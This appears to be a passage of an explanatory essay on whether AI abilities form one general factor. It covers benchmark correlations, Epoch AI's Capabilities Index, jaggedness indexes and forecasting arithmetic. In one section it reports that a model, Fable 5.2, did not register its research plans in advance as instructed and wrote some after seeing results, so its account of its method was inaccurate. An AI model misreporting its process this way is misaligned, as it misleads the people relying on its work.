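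Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Krakauer reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. He gives the range of correlations as 0.42 to 0.96, yet one of those 15 pairs has a correlation of 0.04. The 28 correlations and the range seem to belong to a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five main benchmarks, he gives an average correlation of 0.82, but it would have to be about 0.875 for the first component to explain 90 percent of the variance. He also reports that the effective number of dimensions rose to 1.9 once all 19 models were included, which is impossible if the first component still explains 90 percent. These inconsistencies don't cast doubt on the dominance of the first component, but they are another reason not to rely on the paper for small changes over time.

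Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. After he removes the first component, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. But removing the component would produce nearly the same average even if no abilities traded off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. For five benchmarks with equal leftover spread, this forces the average correlation to be −0.25. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, so hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may be partly separate skills.

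### Old models and new ones

Most of these studies pool models from different years, which is the biggest problem in interpreting them. The table shows invented scores for four older and four newer models.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 70, 70, 80, 80 |
| Biology | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 70, 80 |

The correlation between programming and biology is exactly zero among the older models and also among the newer ones, so knowing that a model is good at programming for its time doesn't help predict how good it is at biology. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, and one component accounts for 98 percent of the variance. Nearly all of this comes from the 50-point gap between the generations, just as the heights of two trees in different gardens correlate strongly over the years because both trees grow. If the newer models were only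 10 points better, the correlation would be 0.5.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, acknowledges this problem in its own data. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But the scores on one of these benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

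To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release dates, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations stayed positive, so a model that was ahead of the trend on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others too. The share was also 77 percent on the same five benchmarks among the seven models released between April and September 2024. Pooling models from different dates therefore makes the general factor look stronger than it is but doesn't create it.

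Whether it is a mistake to pool models from different dates depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. The correlation over time helps predict whether the models of 2028 will beat those of 2026 at both programming and biology, if whatever has been raising both scores continues. To predict whether a new model with outstanding programming scores is also outstanding at biology, a forecaster needs the correlation among models of about the same date.

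### Size, data, ceilings and the choice of tests

Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Kearns tested how much size matters using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, counting problems and sarcasm detection. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 percent. Size therefore explains some of the general factor, but far from all of it.

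Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In a standard factor model, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line as ability increases, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks share. His preferred model adds size and replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent, so the dominant factor seemed to disappear. But a model with the curve and without size gave nearly the same result, 41, 37 and 14 percent, so almost all of the change comes from the curve rather than from size. His method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie behind them, as in Carroll's layers of human abilities.

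A sample of 4,395 models also contains much less independent evidence than a sample of 4,395 people. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Models with the same base tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so a few successful base models can shape the result. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises steadily with model size, although gains from size on one benchmark can accompany losses on another.

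Shared training data could also produce a general factor without any general ability, as overlapping processes do in Thomson's theory. Most language models learn from similar collections of internet text, and a larger collection can improve a model's chemistry, programming and history for separate reasons. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac took a similar view and concluded that benchmark scores show achievement more than intelligence. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and they work to raise those scores at the same time.

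Saturated benchmarks can have the opposite effect and hide a general factor. Suppose random noise typically moves a model's score by one point, while real differences between models are about ten points. Once all the leading models are close to full marks, the real differences might shrink to one point, and half of the remaining variation would be noise. That much noise on two benchmarks would halve the correlation between them, as in the animal tests. Several of Krakauer's benchmarks were close to their ceilings by late 2024, which might explain part of the apparent fall in the general factor.

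The choice of tests also matters, because a factor can't include an ability that nobody has tested. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this as part of the reason some studies found three factors and others found one. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. Nearly all the tests in these studies are questions or computer tasks that a language model can attempt and a program can mark, and almost all the models are language models. The results therefore don't show how the ability to drive a car or fold laundry would correlate with the other abilities.

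An unusual test can rank models very differently from standard benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave ten models Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28 percent of the puzzles, while Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, solved 49 percent. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that the ability is unrelated to the others. But although this kind of test is one of the best measures of g in people, the general factor alone doesn't show that the same is true for AI.

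### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even an imperfect general factor is useful for tracking progress over time. Epoch AI estimates that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so its Capabilities Index combines many of them into one scale, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show how much harder one was than the other. Likewise, models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one let researchers compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026, even if those two share no benchmark.

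The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

- C_m is the model's capability, which is its value on the index.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

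Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the known scores, and it gives a range of plausible values for each. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
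|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same 10-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress might look steady to someone who followed only WeirdML and sudden to someone who followed only ARC-AGI. The index removes this disagreement, although, as Lewis pointed out, the spacing of its scores depends on the assumed curve.

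The index doesn't test whether AI has a single general capability, because its formula gives each model a single capability value. Two models with opposite strengths can have the same value. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own fields. The evidence for a single dimension comes from how closely the formula's predicted scores match the actual ones, and Epoch AI reports a very good match.

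Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model that scores 160 overall. The indexes can therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics for their general level. But because Epoch AI rescales each index to match the general one, they can't show whether AI is progressing faster in mathematics than in software.

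### What remains after the first component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance. That is less than Krakauer's 90 percent, but Epoch AI used a much larger and more varied set of benchmarks. It filled the many gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models, which probably makes the scores look somewhat more alike than they are.

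The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The negative weights mean that Claude was worse at mathematics than its overall level would suggest, not that practice at agent tasks made it worse. The pattern has since partly faded. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better at software than their general index predicts, but that in mathematics Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it.

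Epoch AI uses this small component to discuss two possible reasons the large one exists. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so makes their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers pay to improve them all.

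AI abilities might rise together because they share a deep cause, or the link might be contingent on developers paying to improve many abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either case, but the forecasts differ. If the cause is deep, AI should improve even at tasks that no developer has worked on. If the link is contingent, an ability improves only when somebody pays for it, so broad progress could narrow if the money ran short or went to a few profitable skills.

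The history of AI supports each possibility in part. AlphaGo could only play Go, but language models trained only to predict text outperformed many specialised language programs. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such training might also carry over well to other tasks. The correlations that remain after Krakauer's correction for time are also inconclusive, because a company with more money and better researchers can do more work on every ability.

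Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data, to see whether the general factor predicts their scores. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

### Predicting abilities that nobody has tested

A general factor is most reliable for predicting how a new model will do on an established test. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) gave 65 language models 163 tasks with a total of 109,564 questions. They repeatedly set aside ten models, let a program choose a few questions for each, and predicted those models' scores on 112 other tasks. After 16 questions per model, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Their method combines a general factor with several narrower ones.

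These tasks were new for the ten models, but the program already had the other 55 models' results on them. No such results exist for an ability that nobody has tested. To predict a score with Epoch AI's formula, a forecaster needs the test's difficulty and slope as well as the model's capability. If a model has a capability of 160 and a new test has a slope of 0.1, the model should score 88 percent if the test's difficulty is 140, but only 12 percent if it is 180. The general factor could be equally strong in both cases.

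A forecaster can predict how a model will rank against other models, as long as the new test resembles the old ones. Of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had the lowest correlation with the general factor, at 0.77. A model that is two standard deviations above average on the factor should be about 1.5 above average on that benchmark, give or take 0.6. On a test that is uncorrelated with the factor, the model's expected position is average. A forecaster has good reason to expect scores on a new geology exam to follow the same pattern as scores on existing science benchmarks, but much less reason to expect this of picture puzzles, and almost none to expect it of repairing a sink.

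AI can also reach human level on two abilities years apart, even if they are strongly correlated. Suppose two tests have the same slope but difficulties of 130 and 170, and people score 50 percent on both. Every model that is better at one is also better at the other, but matching people on the second test takes a model 40 points more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart and came out about 14 months apart, so at that pace the delay would be more than two years. If the second test had a difficulty of 250, the delay would be seven years.

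The easiest remedy is to test the ability itself, even crudely. Scores from a few models of different strengths are enough to roughly estimate a test's difficulty and slope, and to show whether the ability follows the general factor at all. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to repair sinks would learn more from watching five robots try than from making any general index more precise.

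## How uneven AI systems are, and how to score unevenness

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but a single model can still be much more capable in some areas than in others. A model could beat all its rivals at both geometry and remembering last week's conversations, yet be far better than people at geometry and far worse than them at remembering. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness.

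*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two OpenAI models on abilities that psychologists measure in people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's layers of human abilities and has shaped almost all major IQ tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

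| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new things and keep them, such as the plot of a film, a user's preferences or the exact words of a short text. Both models scored zero. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters, so neither model could carry what it learned in one conversation into the next unless someone gave it the text again. Retrieval also didn't improve between the two models. Both produced ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

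The scores date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The 10-point maximum also hides strengths, because a model that matches a well-educated adult at mathematics gets the same full marks as one that proves new theorems. Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left physical skills, such as handling objects, out of the profile.

### Averages that penalise weak spots

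In a plain total, a strength makes up for a weakness point by point. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no lasting memory isn't general, however much it knows, because reasoning, learning and memory depend on each other. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where the s's are the scores on n abilities and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts.

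The table shows these averages of the scores above, as percentages. The last column shows a hypothetical GPT-5 whose memory storage score has risen from 0 to 30 percent, a change Fourati also simulates.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |

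The same improvement adds 3 points to the plain average and 54 to the geometric mean. A forecaster who sees an index of AI progress jump should therefore check how the index combines its scores before concluding that AI has improved sharply.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, rather than zero, because he replaces each zero with a tiny floor, one millionth of full marks. With the scores in the table, which average 57 rather than his 58, the same floor gives 15 percent, and a floor of 1 percent would give 39. His preferred measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5, and these figures also depend on the floor. A zero means only that a model failed every question on that part of the test. With some easier questions, it might have scored 5 percent, and the geometric mean would have been far higher.

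Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-5's 24 percent on his measure is closer to those results than its plain average of 58 percent. But the designers of ARC-AGI-2 chose how hard to make the puzzles, and scores on an easier set would have matched the plain average instead.

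His objection to plain averages still holds for some abilities. A worker who forgot everything overnight would be of little use in most jobs, however brilliant. A deaf mathematician, on the other hand, would score zero on hearing and therefore zero on the geometric mean, even though nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. Whether a weak ability is a bottleneck depends on the task and on what can replace the ability, so no single value of p suits all ten abilities.

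### Success against difficulty

All these averages start with a list of separate abilities. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) avoids the list by arranging questions by difficulty. An agent counts as general if it can solve all kinds of problems up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. A household assistant that could do every simple chore and nothing harder would be very general but not very capable.

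In their main example, two agents each attempt six tasks of four questions. Agent A scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three. Agent B scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one and 0 on two. Both average 0.625, and A seems more general because it never fails a task completely. But B fails only on harder questions, whereas A fails at every level of difficulty and gets every question from one subject wrong.

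For example, suppose two tasks are easy, two are medium and two are hard, and each level spans one unit on a difficulty scale from 0 to 3.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks (0 to 1) | 0.625 | 1 |
| Success on medium tasks (1 to 2) | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Success on hard tasks (2 to 3) | 0.625 | 0 |
| Capability | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Spread | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| Generality | 0.69 | 3.02 |

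If ψ(h) is an agent's success rate on problems of difficulty h, the last three rows follow from these definitions:

- Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫h ψ(h) dh. M is large when many of the agent's successes are on hard problems.
- Generality is 1/S.

An agent that solved everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it would have M = Ψ²/2, zero spread and infinite generality. The further an agent's curve is from this single sharp drop, the greater its spread. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't use the curve's steepness, because real curves often rise and fall several times.

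They applied the measure to people, animals and computer programs. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs worked on series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed simple ones with other patterns, so they were highly capable but less general than most of the people. In another test, people, macaques and six image-recognition networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then picked the matching object. People and macaques scored above 60 percent on all the easiest pictures, while every network fell below that on some of them. On a third test, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

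Generality in this sense differs from g. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12 percent of the variance, yet some people were very general, failing almost only on the hardest mazes. Unlike g, the measure describes a single agent, so it is better suited to AI systems that have no natural population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found little sign that more capable agents are narrower. Only one of their 13 comparisons showed a clear negative correlation between capability and generality.

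That one exception disappeared when they changed the scale of difficulty. It came from 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. The first scale counts how many of a flower's ten most similar flowers belong to a different species. The second counts how many yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Capability and generality correlated at −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. Different programs also ranked as the most capable and the most general.

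Capability scores also depend on the spacing of the difficulty scale. If medium difficulty took up two units in the table instead of one, B's capability would be 2.75 and A's 2.5, even with the same answers. Using this measure therefore means choosing how to measure difficulty instead of how to weight abilities. That choice is easiest within one kind of task, where difficulty can be the size of a maze or the number of smells a rat must remember. It is much harder across different kinds of task, such as when deciding whether folding a shirt is more difficult than proving a theorem.

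### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real inner property explains success. They keep only the first assumption. As evidence, they show that language models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer.

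An engineer can aim for a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without assuming that it needs some inner "athletic intelligence". But Dhar and colleagues define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as average performance over all tasks that matter, which requires someone to decide how much each task matters. By that definition, agents A and B are equally general. They later define it as one divided by a spread, citing Hernández-Orallo's measure, under which B is far more general.

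Their formula for the spread also differs from his. Under their formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has a larger spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 1, so a perfectly general agent would become less general by improving. The original formula gives both agents a spread of zero.

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, grades systems on both performance and breadth. An Emerging AGI is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent AGI at least matches the median skilled adult. Expert and Virtuoso correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Superhuman system is better than everyone. To earn a level, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it can be far better at some. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes these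 levels as a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it.

A "most tasks" rule and a "floor" rule can give the same AI system very different grades. GPT-5 scored at least 4 out of 10 on eight of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks profile, but its lowest score was 0. A forecaster who reads that AI has reached a certain level needs to know which rule the grader used and how many weak abilities it allowed.

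### An index of jaggedness

The idea of jaggedness is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines needed little computation for abstract reasoning but a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. Morris and colleagues trace the word to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, who found that people couldn't tell whether AI could do a task from how difficult it seemed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He contrasted language models with children, whose abilities mostly improve together as they grow up. In April 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick called the best models of the time a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work but too unreliable to use without human experts (quoted in Willison, 2025).

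Morris and colleagues measure unevenness with a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap each result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme strength can't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model with the same result on every task scores 0, whether that result is above or below the human average.

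They illustrate it with only two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks smoother because it improved more on its weak side, but the tests' maximum scores make this result more likely. The competition has 15 questions, and the average contestant solved 6.24 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is only (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so it could gain only about 0.5, compared with about 2.6 on the visual puzzles. The index would still have fallen if both abilities had improved by the same large amount.

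The index also depends on the comparison group. People who enter a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than the average adult. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise the index to 2.01 for the older model and 1.27 for the newer one. This kind of index is useful for tracking one family of models on a fixed set of tests, as long as the tests are hard enough that scores can still rise.

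### Proofs and research proposals

By autumn 2026, the best models had strengths that neither of these profiles could show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing, so comparing the model with people is more informative.

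*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes such a comparison for the ability to judge research ideas. A language model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The paper estimates that a human researcher would agree with the answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

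With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure would probably be lower for ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. The answers are opinions, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. The test is therefore good evidence that models' preferences differ from experts', but weaker evidence that the models' preferences are worse.

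*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly fills this gap. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals, in four fields, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same problems and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these proposals were not good ideas that people had missed. The experts found the AI proposals nearly as well presented as the human papers, but much less likely to succeed.

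One plausible reason models do better at proofs than at research proposals is that proofs are easier to check. A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of a hundred has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and a program can pick out the proof that works. Nobody can sort 500 research proposals this way. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a judge chooses one from each random pair. Choosing at random gives a good proposal 50 percent of the time. If the judge picks correctly in 60 percent of the pairs with one good and one bad proposal, the share of good choices across all pairs rises to 55 percent. It rises to about 64 percent if the judge is right in 77 percent of those mixed pairs, and to 75 percent if the judge is always right.

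Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can automatically reward a model for every correct answer. Karpathy explains the spikes in models' abilities this way, and Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness. If they are right, abilities should lag wherever good feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. The results on mathematics and research proposals fit this explanation but are too few to confirm it.

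### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Some of a model's apparent weaknesses come from the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports the model's results in two setups. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software also kept the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed it when it grew too long.

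| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With notes only, more reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 24 points. It also made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. When the software kept its reasoning, medium effort already gave a nearly perfect score, so extra effort made almost no difference. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

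Business Standard explains that ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare different companies' models fairly. The other setup is more natural for a comparison with people, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The 62.7 percent is therefore a poor measure of how well Astra can understand a new game, but it shows how much one bottleneck can lower a score. Astra already had the reasoning skills for a nearly perfect score, and could use them fully only when it could build on its earlier thoughts.

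One of GPT-5's zeros in 2025 was on a test of adaptation, part of the score for on-the-spot reasoning, in which the system has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 requires a harder version of the same skill, so the result suggests that this gap has narrowed a great deal in about a year. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize cautions that the result doesn't prove that AGI has arrived, because the benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Remembering one's own reasoning during a game is also much easier than learning on the job for months.

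### Expert work without a sense of when to stop

Mollick's newer tests are closer to ordinary professional work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), he counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met it.

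Mollick first asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try. He then asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before cities invited bids. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

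In a research paper, Fable found that new company registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same percentage when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its plans in advance, but it didn't do this properly and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

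The course website Mollick requested had similar problems. Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature class that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, the second was a childish game, and some explanations of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Fable could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

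In a larger project, Mollick had Fable lead a group of AI agents in building 3D worlds, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article about the tests. The agents made 328 worlds in the first two days, but the quality varied and the teams kept repeating each other's themes, so he told them to stop building new worlds and polish the old ones. Within days, the agents had created a bureaucracy to manage the polishing, with a rulebook of 87,000 words.

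These tests are better at revealing kinds of weakness than at measuring how common each kind is. One person chose the tasks and judged the results, no human experts did the same tasks for comparison, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. Repeating the tests is also expensive. Downes (2026) found them convincing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* but couldn't try them himself because he couldn't afford more than a few minutes of Fable.

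Still, the failures have something in common with the results on research proposals. Fable carried out tasks well but was bad at deciding what was worth doing, what to leave out and when the work was finished. A person can make these decisions for a short task in a sentence or two, but when a project runs for days without supervision, a single bad decision can waste most of the work.

### Gaps that close, move or disappear behind tools

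Several of the weaknesses in the 2025 profile have clearly shrunk. Others have become apparent since, and a fixed profile can miss them. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list don't include the judgement to choose a good research question or to stop polishing, so a system could score 100 percent on their measure and still write a 182-page paper that nobody wants to read.

Part of this movement comes from the people who look for weaknesses. ARC Prize says its tests target the remaining gap between AI and people, and it builds a harder generation when models catch up. AI will therefore do badly on some test for as long as anyone can design one, even while its total number of weaknesses falls. This means a growing list of new failures can't show that AI is as jagged as before. To find out, researchers would need to keep running the old tests and choose new tasks from real work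 without first checking which ones AI fails.

The weaknesses have also become harder to describe. Mollick writes that the jaggedness he sees is no longer mainly simple errors and hallucinations. He was sometimes unsure whether a bad result came from Fable's poor taste, a difference in taste or his own vague instructions. A test with a clear right answer can't settle such cases, and experts can settle them only when they agree.

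Tools can also cover a weakness without removing it. A model that is bad at long multiplication can use a calculator, and one with no lasting memory can keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because systems can often pass broader tests by working around what they lack. Morris and colleagues note that people use tools too, and that a system with tools may have a very different profile from the model alone. A test should exclude tools if its purpose is to understand the model, but allow them if its purpose is to forecast what AI will do in offices.

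Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, because it seems to follow from how developers build and train current models. They also mention that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. It would have to notice its weaknesses, which Fable failed to do in Mollick's tests. It would also need feedback good enough to learn from, which is easy to get for a calculation but hard for a research plan.

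For most practical purposes, a tool that fully compensates for a weakness is as good as fixing the weakness, but few tools do this. An AI office assistant with good notes can remember every deadline and client's name, but it will have more trouble with things nobody thinks to write down, such as which client means no when he says he will think about it.

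## What this means for predicting a tipping point

A tipping point is a short period in which a small gain in AI abilities produces a very large change in what AI can do. Whether to expect one depends on which abilities it requires and how close together AI gains them. The three views of intelligence imply different answers, and the worked examples below use simple arithmetic to show how much the difference matters. The numbers in them are illustrations, not forecasts.

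### One date or ten

Suppose a forecaster lists ten abilities and gives each an 80 percent chance of reaching human level by a certain year. If a single quantity drives all ten, they reach human level together, so the chance that all ten do so by that year is also 80 percent. If the abilities are independent, that chance is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The table adds two looser requirements and a middle case, in which the arrival dates follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5.

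| Abilities at human level by that year | Arrive together | Correlate at 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 80% | 38% | 11% |
| At least eight | 80% | 69% | 68% |
| At least one | 80% | 99% | over 99.99% |

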